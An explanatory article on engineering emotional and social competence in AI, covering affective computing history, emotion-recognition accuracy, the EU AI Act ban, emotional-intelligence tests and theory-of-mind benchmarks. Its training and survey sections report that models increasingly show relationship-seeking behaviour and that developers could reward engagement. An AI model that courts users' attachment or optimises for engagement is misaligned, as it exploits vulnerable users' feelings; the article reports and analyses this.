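# Engineering emotional and social competence in AI systems

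## What emotional and social competence means in an AI system

An emotionally and socially competent AI system can detect what a person feels, work out why, respond in a way that suits the person and the occasion, and keep doing so as the relationship develops. Researchers have worked on parts of this since the 1990s in affective computing, the study and building of machines that detect, interpret, simulate or respond to human emotion. It became a public issue once chatbots became fluent enough for people to talk to them about their problems.

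### Five abilities in one exchange

Suppose a woman types to a chatbot one evening, "My father died on Tuesday, and I keep picking up the phone to tell him the football scores." The chatbot says it is sorry, and that of course she reaches for the phone, because he was the person she told. Then it asks who won tonight. Most people would call that a good reply, but calling it emotionally intelligent groups together five abilities that can exist separately.

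One is *recognising an emotion*. The woman's message contains no word for a feeling, so a system has to infer her grief from the death and the habit she mentions. A program that detects bereavement and pastes in the text of a condolence card has only recognised grief.

*Understanding its cause* takes more than labelling the emotion. The phone hurts because calling her father was how they spent time together. If she had written that they hadn't spoken for ten years, the label might still be grief, but asking about the football would be a blunder because she might also feel guilt or relief.

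*Replying with empathy* concerns the wording of the reply. A tired nurse can find the right words out of long practice even when a heartbroken friend cannot. Whether the system *feels anything* is a further question. The reply is not enough to answer it, because a speaker who shares the user's grief could write the same sentence as one who feels nothing.

*Managing a relationship over time* is an ability that shows only later, so a single reply can't reveal whether a system has it. A good friend would remember that the funeral is next week, and would worry if, after three months, the woman was writing to the chatbot every night and had stopped calling her brother.

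In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same division. They propose grading a system on how well it senses emotional cues, explains them, responds, and adapts over short or long periods. They leave out feeling because they see no reason to think AI systems are conscious and no clear way to find out. The second reason somewhat weakens the first, since a lack of evidence tells us little when nobody knows how to look for it. Still, leaving out feeling is sound practice, because researchers can test the other four abilities without first solving the problem of consciousness.

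Psychologists already have a notion that fits such tests. *Ability emotional intelligence* is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, which examiners measure with scored answers and not by self-report. The best-known instrument is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, whose authors also count the use of emotions to help thinking. As Parks and colleagues explain, there are rival notions. Trait emotional intelligence covers people's typical emotional behaviour and their view of themselves, which psychologists collect by questionnaire, and Daniel Goleman's "mixed" model adds motivation and personality. Neither carries over well to a machine. A chatbot's answer to a question about how it usually handles its moods is one more piece of generated text, whereas its answer to a scored problem is right or wrong whatever lies behind it. (Current systems score well on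 such problems.)

*Theory of mind* is the capacity to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. Suppose the bereaved woman adds that her brother is travelling and has not heard the news. To give her good advice on what to say to him, an AI system has to distinguish what she knows from what he knows, and recognise that he is cheerful because he doesn't know about the death. According to the appraisal theories that Parks and colleagues review, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates events. Anger, for example, comes from taking something as a demeaning offence, and guilt from judging one's own act a moral failing. If so, explaining a feeling requires some understanding of the beliefs behind it.

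When studying AI systems, it is safer to define emotional and social competence as skill and to ask separately whom the skill serves. Parks and colleagues include intentions in the definition. They hold that a person who reads others' feelings in order to cheat them is less emotionally intelligent than one who uses the same skill for mutual benefit, and they want evaluators of AI to reward good intentions accordingly. Their view has some merit, since we do not usually praise a con artist's sensitivity. But it is a poor definition for studying machines. If competence included kindness, no system could be both competent and exploitative, and competent systems would be good for their users by definition.

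### From ELIZA to general-purpose assistants

The first chatbot could give fitting replies without understanding the conversation. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence using a template and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. For example, it kept "hate" from "It seems that you hate me" and printed "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty keywords, and only four words ("sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick") triggered the program's most sympathetic line, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed".

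The bereaved woman used none of the four. Given her message, the published script would drop everything after the comma, find "my" followed by a word for a relative, and print "Tell me more about your family". A reader could take that reply as tactful, but the next frame under the same rule would produce "Who else in your family died on Tuesday".

Weizenbaum chose the psychotherapist's role because it lets a speaker seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, and so supplies the understanding. Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to convince that no human was typing, and he saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could sustain the illusion. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot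 Dedicated His Life*, he wrote in the 1970s that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

People now use the term *ELIZA effect* for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output resembles that of someone who understands. Weizenbaum's evidence for it was anecdotal. He did not say how many subjects he had in mind, and he proposed controlled experiments without reporting any. Still, if fifty keywords could make people feel heard, then feeling heard is weak evidence that a program has understood. The effect does not prove that later systems lack understanding. Weizenbaum's test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. ELIZA, which discarded nearly all of its input, could not do this, but present-day chatbots routinely can.

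Affective computing got its name and its programme three decades later. Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", and proposed that engineers give computers the ability to recognise emotions, to express them and in some cases to "have" them, in quotation marks. Picard drew on psychology and neuroscience to argue that emotion plays an essential part in perception and rational decision, and is not an optional addition to an intelligent machine. For example, happy people who hear an ambiguous word are more likely to write "presents" than "presence", and sad people are more likely to write "banned" than "band". Rats without an auditory cortex still learn to fear a tone that comes before a shock. These findings concern brains, and leave open whether a machine that works differently needs anything like emotion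 to reason, or even to deal well with people's feelings.

Picard's definition included deliberate influence on emotion from the start, and a chapter of the book covers ethical worries and less desirable uses. But Picard expressly left out how people feel about their computers and how those feelings develop. These became the main subject with *companion systems*, AI products designed for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika, which opened to the public in 2017, offers its users a single persistent partner to talk to, while Character.AI offers a large cast of characters. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT came later, and their makers presented them chiefly as tools for information and work.

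### How developers make a chatbot

The reply about the football scores was not scripted. Systems of this kind generate replies with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers usually set those numbers in three stages.

The first is pretraining. The developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, have it predict each next word or fragment of a word, and adjust its numbers to make the actual next one more probable. The text includes novels, letters, advice columns and forum threads by people in mourning. Capturing a good deal about how bereaved people think and write helps the network predict what follows "My father died on Tuesday, and I". At this stage, however, the network only continues documents, so given the woman's message, it might carry on in her voice.

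The next step is fine-tuning on example replies. People write or select good answers to a range of messages, and the developers continue training the model on these with the same procedure, so that the probable continuation of a user's message becomes an assistant's answer to it. The examples also set how formal and how long the answers are, and how readily they express sympathy.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the network generates replies, each reply gets a numerical score called a reward, and the developers adjust the network to make high-scoring replies more likely. A program can often check and score a sum or a piece of code, but not a condolence. Developers therefore collect human judgements, commonly by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. They use these judgements to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how good a reply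 is, and then use its score in place of human judgements. A company could also reward engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the system.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated interactions, while people go on using them for months. A judge who reads the reply about the football can tell whether it is kind and apt, but not whether the woman will still be ringing her brother in three months. This kind of training therefore directly affects how empathic a reply is, but hardly affects how well the model manages a relationship. Even memory has to be added to the network, because a chatbot can refer to last week's conversation only if the product stores it, or notes on it, and feeds the text back in.

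### How many people turn to AI for comfort

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from a few per cent to more than half, mostly because surveys word the question differently. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. About one in five adults under 30 got emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

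*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a much larger figure. In a survey that Elon University ran in May 2026, 27% of US adults who use the internet were "companion users". But the researchers counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves, which was the most common purpose, at 66% of the group. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings and 20% had turned to AI when lonely, or about 9% and 5% of all the internet users, which is close to what Pew found.

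Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain, chosen to match the census, and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Looser wording produces higher figures. *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, from the trade digest OPEN MINDS, covers a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in which 53.6% said they used chatbots to help with stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's figure of 12% for American teenagers, while Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companion use as high as 70%.

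Counting conversations instead of people gives an even smaller number. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts emotional support at roughly 3% of conversations with general-purpose models, although about a quarter of people report having used AI for it. Both figures can be true because someone who asks for forty recipes and writes once about a divorce has used AI for emotional support, but in only one conversation out of 41. The US evidence suggests that about one adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support and perhaps one in twenty for company. That is many millions of people, most of whom use chatbots mainly for other things.

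People who use AI for companionship mostly use general-purpose products. Of the Elon survey's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. In the British sample, 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used AI designed for companionship. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum on AI companionship which suggests that many people weren't looking for a companion when they found one, but were using an assistant for something else.

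The distinction between a companion system and an assistant reflects what the maker designed the product for. It is a poor guide to how people use the product, and perhaps a less and less reliable guide to how it behaves. Kirk and colleagues ran 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 through 100 test prompts. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for *relationship-seeking behaviour*, meaning conduct that invites a social bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. An AI judge may rate such behaviour differently from a human, but it is difficult to attribute a rise of that size over two years to the judge alone.

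Developers now have systems that can produce the reply about the football, and a training method that draws on what people approve of. This raises the questions of whether such competence is easier to build than general intelligence, and whether systems optimised for how users feel serve those users or exploit them.

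## Recognising emotions from faces, voices and text

Engineers have worked on recognition longer than on any other part of emotional competence, and companies have made bold promises about it. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of research on the face, recounts that Microsoft's website once advertised software that detected anger, contempt, fear and other emotions in video. The site described these emotions as universally communicated by particular facial expressions. Psychologists dispute that claim, and what a recognition system measures depends on whether it is true.

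### From a signal to a label

A customer might tell an automated telephone agent, "That's fine." *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) uses this phrase to show why a transcript may not be enough, since the customer could be conceding, joking or signalling frustration. To tell these apart, a system starts from a signal, in this case a sound recording with its pitch, loudness and pauses. In other cases, the signal is video of a face or typed words.

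The system then turns the signal into numbers, called features. Engineers used to choose features by hand, such as average pitch and the speed of speech. Most now use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes after training on a great deal of speech, video or text. For example, *Foundation Model Embeddings Meet Blended Emotions* (2026) describes a system that uses a Google model to convert two seconds of video into 3,072 numbers, none of which necessarily corresponds to anything a person could name.

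The Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978, breaks any facial expression into "action units", each the visible effect of one muscle or group of muscles. Unit 4 is a lowered brow and unit 12 is a raised lip corner. The system describes movements and does not name emotions. Human coders train for weeks and then code video frame by frame, so researchers have automated the job. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used a neural network to score 36 facial actions in 45,231 videos of people's reactions, sampling one frame a second. According to Barrett and colleagues, automated coding programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing images, but less than 83% of the time in a 2017 contest with everyday pictures.

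A system needs labelled examples to learn which features indicate which emotions. For MSP-Podcast, the largest collection of emotional speech, at least five people listened to each clip and recorded the emotion they heard. Developers train the system to predict those judgements from the features.

The output can be a category, such as "angry", or a position on scales. Parks and colleagues describe the best-known scales, James Russell's, which place feelings by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (activated or calm). A furious shout and a shriek of delight are both high in arousal but at opposite ends of valence. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained networks to predict listeners' average ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, each between 1 and 7. With either kind of output, the system has learned to predict what annotators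 would say about a clip, so it measures the speaker's feelings only to the extent that the annotators were right about them.

### What a scowl shows

*From seeing to showing* summarises the psychologist Paul Ekman's argument that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise exist in all cultures and have universally recognisable expressions. The expression for anger is a scowl, with lowered brows, widened eyes and tightened lips. Ekman did not claim that angry people always scowl, since they may hide their anger out of politeness or express it with local variations. But on this view there is a core pattern, and an observer who finds it has good evidence of anger.

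According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain creates emotions by combining valence and arousal with concepts a person has learned. Emotions are therefore not biologically fixed kinds, and the same bodily sensations may be anxiety in one situation and excitement in another. If the theory is right, people should express the same emotion in different ways. A man who is angry with his employer, for example, may smile because smiling serves his purpose better than scowling.

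In the 2019 review, Barrett and four other researchers examine whether faces are a reliable enough guide to emotion for the people who rely on them, without trying to settle which theory is correct. They cite an analysis of 76 studies in which people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes on average, with figures for single emotions from 11% to 35%. An earlier analysis found that people still made the expected face more often than chance for every emotion tested except fear. The evidence from outside the laboratory, where a defender of Ekman could expect stronger emotions than in experiments and less restraint than from volunteers on camera, is not much better. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the smile that supposedly marks genuine happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with somebody.

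Moreover, these figures give the probability of a scowl when someone is angry, while a recognition system needs the probability of anger when someone scowls, which can be very different. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. Suppose we observe an office worker at 1,000 moments, and she is angry at 40 of them and scowls at 10 of those 40. Suppose she also scowls at 5% of the other 960 moments, or 48 times, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. Then only 10 of her 58 scowls, about one in six, indicate anger. The 40 and the 5% are invented, but nobody can replace the 5% with a well-established figure, because most studies do not report how often people make a face without the matching emotion.

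Suppose a woman scowls at a friend as a joke. This example partly supports both sides of the theoretical dispute. The joke works only if her friend knows that a scowl stands for anger, so the two share something like Ekman's code. But a system that reports anger is wrong about her feelings, and a sharper image of her eyebrows would not help. The system would need information about what her friend had just said. Context matters more to anyone building a recognition system than that dispute does. Ekman's followers accept that people scowl in concentration, and Barrett and colleagues accept that facial movements carry information. The evidence is against reading a face without its context, which is what the commercial systems offered to do.

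### When annotators disagree

A system that learns from human labels inherits any disagreement among the people who supplied them. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests covering 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages, gives the example of a clip that one listener hears as neutral, two as angry and two as sad. Since there is no majority, developers can either discard the clip or use the proportions (0.2, 0.4 and 0.4) as its label. Discarding it makes the test easier than real life, where some speech is ambiguous.

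Disagreement among listeners also limits how accurate a system can be. Suppose listeners judge 100 clips as either angry or sad. They all agree on 60 clips, and on each of the other 40, 60% of them choose anger. A system does best by always giving the more common answer. It will then match a randomly chosen listener on all 60 clear clips and, on average, on 24 of the disputed ones, for an accuracy of 84%. Scoring it against the majority vote of five new listeners raises the limit only to about 87%, because such a panel will choose anger on a disputed clip about 68% of the time. More training cannot raise these limits, because the remaining errors come from the choice of listeners.

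*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that adults are about 80% accurate on perhaps the most standard set of photographs of facial expressions. An AI system that scored 70% on similar photographs would be close to human performance. A score of 95% would suggest that the system had picked up quirks of the collection.

### Voice and multimodal systems in 2026

Recent systems that recognise emotions from voices do much better than chance, but still make many mistakes. For VocalAffectBench, a benchmark from the company Besimple AI, speakers read the same short script in several assigned emotions, so that the words did not reveal the emotion. Debaupte and colleagues tested six commercial and open systems on 280 clips, 40 for each of seven labels. Guessing would score 14.3%, while the systems averaged 35.1% and the best, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 44.3%.

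The systems erred towards "neutral", giving that answer 45% of the time though only one clip in seven was neutral. They identified just 15% of the fearful clips, which would be a serious weakness in a telephone service meant to notice frightened callers. It is hard to say how far the systems fall short of people, because a single reviewer checked each clip against the emotion the speaker had been asked to express, and no panel of listeners took the test.

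Scores depend heavily on whether the speech is acted. A conventional classifier that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison reaches 92.7% on EmoDB, a collection of scripted German performed by ten speakers. The researchers also further trained Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes in sound and produces text, and measured its F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. Its F1 averaged 66.0 on acted speech and 40.1 on speech from podcasts, talk shows and television. The model stayed below 40 even on MSP-Podcast, which has roughly 213,000 clips, so a shortage of examples does not explain the gap. Part of it may come from the labels. In acted collections the label is usually the emotion the actor meant to express, while in the others it is the emotion listeners thought they heard.

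People who are asked to pose an emotion produce expressions much closer to Ekman's patterns than they do when they feel it, so a system trained on posed photographs learns what people believe about expressions. Even professional actors do not all follow these patterns. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* reports research in which actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of faces, and similar faces did not reliably mean the same emotion.

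Culture also matters, though more for some outputs than others. Halmai and Gosztolya trained a network on about 100 hours of English speech and then adapted it to Taiwanese Mandarin. With ten hours of Mandarin, it predicted arousal (how worked up a speaker is) at least as well as a network trained on 100 hours of Mandarin alone. Matching that network on valence (how pleased the speaker is) took 20 hours. The cues to arousal therefore seem to carry over between languages more easily than the cues to valence. But valence was hard to predict even for the network whose emotional training was only in Mandarin. Its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.37, against 0.61 for arousal (1 would be perfect), so crossing cultures is not the only difficulty. With faces, a change of culture can reverse the meaning. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea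 interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face, Ekman's expression of fear, as a threat, so a system using American labels would classify a threatening person there as frightened.

Multimodal models, which combine video, sound and words, should do better because one channel can make up for another. *EmoS* (2026) reports 61.1% accuracy for Gemini 3, and 70.3% for a version of the open model Qwen-3 with extra training, on 800 samples with high-confidence labels. Performance looks much worse when inputs are damaged or missing. In *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026), the best of seven models had an F1 of 46.6. Several of the seven were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5.4 nano, which scored 26.2, so these results don't show the limit of what AI can do. They do suggest that scores on clean recordings are poor predictors of performance in a dark room or on a bad telephone line.

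Zhang and colleagues also found that asking Qwen2-Audio to first transcribe the speech lowered its scores on most collections of acted speech but raised them on six of the seven collections of natural speech. The actors often say the same sentence in every emotion, while people speaking naturally tend to choose words related to how they feel.

### Emotional cues in text

A chatbot usually has only the user's words, but they may describe the whole situation. The bereaved woman's message about the football scores is better evidence of her grief than any photograph of her face. Developers no longer need to train a special network to detect such cues, because they can ask a general-purpose language model in plain English.

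In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab detected emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations on a large scale. They wrote 25 classifiers, each an instruction to a language model. One checks whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". The model receives the message with some of the conversation before it, and answers yes, no or unsure.

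The classifiers work in two tiers. Five broad ones check the entire conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. The system runs the 20 narrower classifiers only if a relevant broad one fires. Twelve of the narrower ones concern the user's messages, six the assistant's messages and two an exchange between them. This design saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion, but the second tier cannot detect anything the first tier misses.

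Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on over 3 million conversations without any person reading them, which protected users' privacy but prevented anyone from checking the classifications against the conversations. They tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples and compared the results with a survey. Among some 400 respondents, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This moderately supports using the classifiers to compare groups, which is all the researchers recommend, but it does not show that the classification of a single conversation is correct. They also used the classifiers in a month-long trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that heavier chatbot use in this trial was associated with greater loneliness and dependence.

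These classifiers detect language that suggests a feeling, which people can write without having the feeling. A novelist who asks for help with a lonely character might set off the loneliness classifier. The classifiers can also miss a feeling that someone does have. The conversations from ChatGPT itself were spoken, but the classifiers worked from transcripts, so a customer's bitter "That's fine" would have looked like consent.

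### The EU's restriction at work and in education

The European Union has banned some uses of emotion recognition, partly because of doubts about the technology. Article 5(1)(f) of the 2024 AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

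Recital 44 of the Act gives the scientific rationale. It lists the systems' main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three that Barrett and colleagues named in 2019, in the same order. It adds that the systems are intrusive and that employers and schools hold power over the people they would monitor.

The second reason is more durable. Better systems would weaken the argument from accuracy, but a camera that could always tell when a pupil was bored would be more intrusive than one that guessed. The argument from accuracy also fits poorly with the rest of the Act. It applies equally to shops and border posts, where the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. It also applies to medicine, where a mistaken reading could do more harm than in an office.

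Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the exceptions are narrow. An employer may not use the medical exception to monitor staff for stress or burnout, or the safety exception to prevent theft. Detecting a pilot's fatigue needs no exception, because fatigue and pain are not emotions under the Act. The ban also depends on whose emotions a company infers. This article bans a call centre from tracking its employees' anger by their voices, but not its customers' anger.

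The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that infers emotions from the wording of employees' messages, because wording is not biometric data. The Act's separate bans on manipulation and the EU's data-protection law may still apply.

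## Understanding emotions and handling social situations

A system that labels a caller as angry still has to work out why she is angry and what would help. Psychologists use written problems to test both skills in people. Language models can take the same tests, since the problems and answers are text.

### How an ability test is built and scored

In one published test problem, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting credit for it. The test-taker has to choose the most effective reaction for Michael: arguing with the colleague, talking to his own superior, silently resenting the colleague, or stealing an idea back. According to the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* (2025), the right choice is to talk to the superior.

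Writing the answer key for such a test is hard, and test-makers do it in several ways. Experts chose the best action for each of the 44 short stories in the Situational Test of Emotion Management. The answers to its companion, the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, come from appraisal theory, which ties each emotion to a way of evaluating events. In one item, Kevin learns unexpectedly that he will be promoted, and the test-taker must say whether he most likely feels pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt. The keyed answer is joy. In one part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, the test-taker picks two of four thoughts and earns half a point for each healthy one, such as putting a setback in perspective, and nothing for an unhealthy one, such as blaming oneself.

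In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

| Test | Models | People, original samples | People, newer samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion management | 78% | 52% | 69% |
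| Emotion understanding | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| Blended emotions | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Regulating one's own emotions (Geneva) | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Managing others' emotions (Geneva) | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The 56% comes from the people the makers first tried the tests on, many of them students. For another part of the study, 467 adults in Britain and the United States took the original tests, the first two in shortened form, and averaged 62%, so the models' lead is probably nearer 20 points than 25. That lead is over the average person, and human scores on the test of blended emotions varied so much that about one person in six would have matched the models, if the scores followed a bell curve.

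Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, and gave each of the 467 adults both versions of one test. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46, so people who did well on one tended to do well on the other. The versions were almost equally difficult on average, but only because large differences between individual tests cancelled out. People scored 93% on the model's emotion-management test and 69% on the original, which suggests that the model's wrong options were too easy to rule out. On the blended-emotions test, they scored 47% on the model's version and 68% on the original. ChatGPT-4 had the original questions and answers to work from, though raters found only 12% of its stories similar to an original one. It was better at reproducing the form of the questions than at matching their difficulty.

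These models are now old. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the emotion-understanding test, after removing nine questions whose answers seemed debatable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored 90.9%, or 30 of the 33 remaining questions. That leaves little room for later models to show improvement, and researchers have written harder tests. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FACET, which has 480 items in English and Chinese. On the questions with fixed answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.4% in English and 64.3% in Chinese, and GPT-5 scored 53.8% and 63.0%. Items about concealed feelings were the hardest, and none of the nine models got more than 38.3% of them right in English.

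### From test scores to competence

Experts can be wrong about what Michael should do. If his superior is the colleague's closest friend, he may do better to talk to the colleague. Kevin might well feel proud. Appraisal theory links pride to reaching a goal by one's own actions, but few people use the word so strictly. Instead of relying on experts or theory, some tests, including the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, can give credit according to how many people in a large sample chose an answer, but then anyone who understands a situation better than the majority loses marks.

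Fang and colleagues removed the nine questions that at least a fifth of their reviewers thought people of different backgrounds might reasonably answer differently. Parks and colleagues, whose work was funded by the chatbot company Inflection AI, describe a study in which people found some of a model's "wrong" answers on the same test plausible. They add that the test assumes Western norms for showing emotion. If the answer key is disputable, a model can lose marks for sensible answers or gain them for having learned the psychologists' theory from textbooks. Still, stealing an idea back isn't the right answer for Michael under any respectable theory, and a test-taker who reliably rejects such options knows something about people.

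Memorization is another possible explanation for the high scores, but the results are fairly good evidence against it as the main one. Schlegel and colleagues link to full public lists of the questions for three of their five tests, so the models may have seen these in training. If memorization were the main explanation, the models' lead over people should be largest on those three tests, but it averaged 21 points there and 30 points on the two Geneva tests. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Geneva questions may have been in the training text too.

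High scores may also reflect general ability. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) asked models to rate how strongly characters in a dialogue felt various emotions. The models' scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects. The test therefore added little to what MMLU already showed about a model, though this doesn't make the models' knowledge of emotions less real.

The multiple-choice format is a more serious problem, because a real Michael would not supply four options. He might complain about his colleague without asking for advice, and an adviser would have to notice what he wanted, find the words, and respond when he said that his boss never listens. Parks and colleagues reviewed about ten existing benchmarks and found that most used only text and a single exchange, and that few checked whether a reply would be safe or good for the person. In one of these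 benchmarks, EmotionQueen, GPT-4 wrote the users' messages and a grader built on GPT-4 marked the replies, so a model could gain marks by resembling GPT-4.

### False beliefs

In a classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The people being tested must say where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer correctly that she will look in the basket, they have to separate Sally's belief from the facts, which very young children usually fail to do. In harder versions, they must work out what one character believes about another character's belief. *CogToM* (2026) collects some of these.

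The early results for language models were good. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But Tomer Ullman showed that such success could be fragile. In a common version of the task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the label no longer fooled them.

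*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a larger test by Sclar and colleagues, who generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects, then selected ones that models were likely to get wrong. GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. These are worst-case scores, and adults also make mistakes on some altered versions of the task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many later models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help them keep track of who saw what.

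By 2026, researchers took it for granted that models could pass the standard task and were debating what explained their success. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that larger models do better, citing results for 41 open models from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). Patterns in the wording of the stories explain some, but not all, of how people respond to such tasks.

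Sahin and colleagues looked for the mechanism that tracks a character's beliefs in two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. They used pairs of nearly identical stories in which Alice watches an object being moved in the first story and looks away in the second. They copied the output of one small component at a time from the model's run on the first story into its run on the second, and measured how much the answer shifted. Components in the middle layers registered whether Alice's belief differed from the facts. Components in later layers then retrieved either the old location or the new one.

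The researchers then replaced Alice's belief with a photograph taken before the move and, in another version, with code that copies a list before the list changes. Largely the same components in Qwen responded. The signal for "out of date" from the photograph stories shifted answers on the belief stories slightly more than the belief stories' own signal did. People seem to be different, because a region of the brain above and behind the right ear responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

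In these stories a false belief is an outdated record, so a model that detects outdated records is using a valid method, even if the method also works on photographs and a sceptic might not call it a theory of mind. The more important limitation is that the test covers only beliefs that have gone out of date. People's beliefs also depend on whom they trust and what they would rather not notice. A man who refuses to see that his marriage is failing, for example, is not wrong because he missed a change. The experiment leaves open whether models have further mechanisms for such cases.

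### Pursuing a goal in conversation

A model can also infer what someone believes and then fail to use that inference. SOTOPIA, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires models to apply such inferences. Two models each play a character with a personality and a private goal. Each model must pursue its goal in character and keep the conversation natural, according to the instructions that *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reproduces for a hard subset of the tasks. A character can speak, gesture, act or leave. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports 450 tasks, some cooperative, some competitive and some mixed, with at most 20 turns per conversation.

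*One Model, All Roles* (2026) explains that another model then scores each character on seven scales. A character can gain up to 10 points each for achieving its goal, behaving believably and gaining knowledge, and lose up to 10 each for giving away a secret or breaking a social rule. Effects on the relationship and on the character's finances each count from −5 to 5.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o, paired with another GPT-4o, scored 8.19 out of 10 for achieving its goals on the full set of tasks and 6.97 on the hard ones. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length, scored 6.65 and 6.20 on the hard tasks, so their strength in mathematics did not carry over to social situations. *SocialRL* (2026) reports that the much newer GPT-5.5 averaged 7.99 on the hard tasks across four different partners. It scored 8.77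 when the small model Qwen3-8B played the other character, but only 6.95 when GPT-5.5 played both characters.

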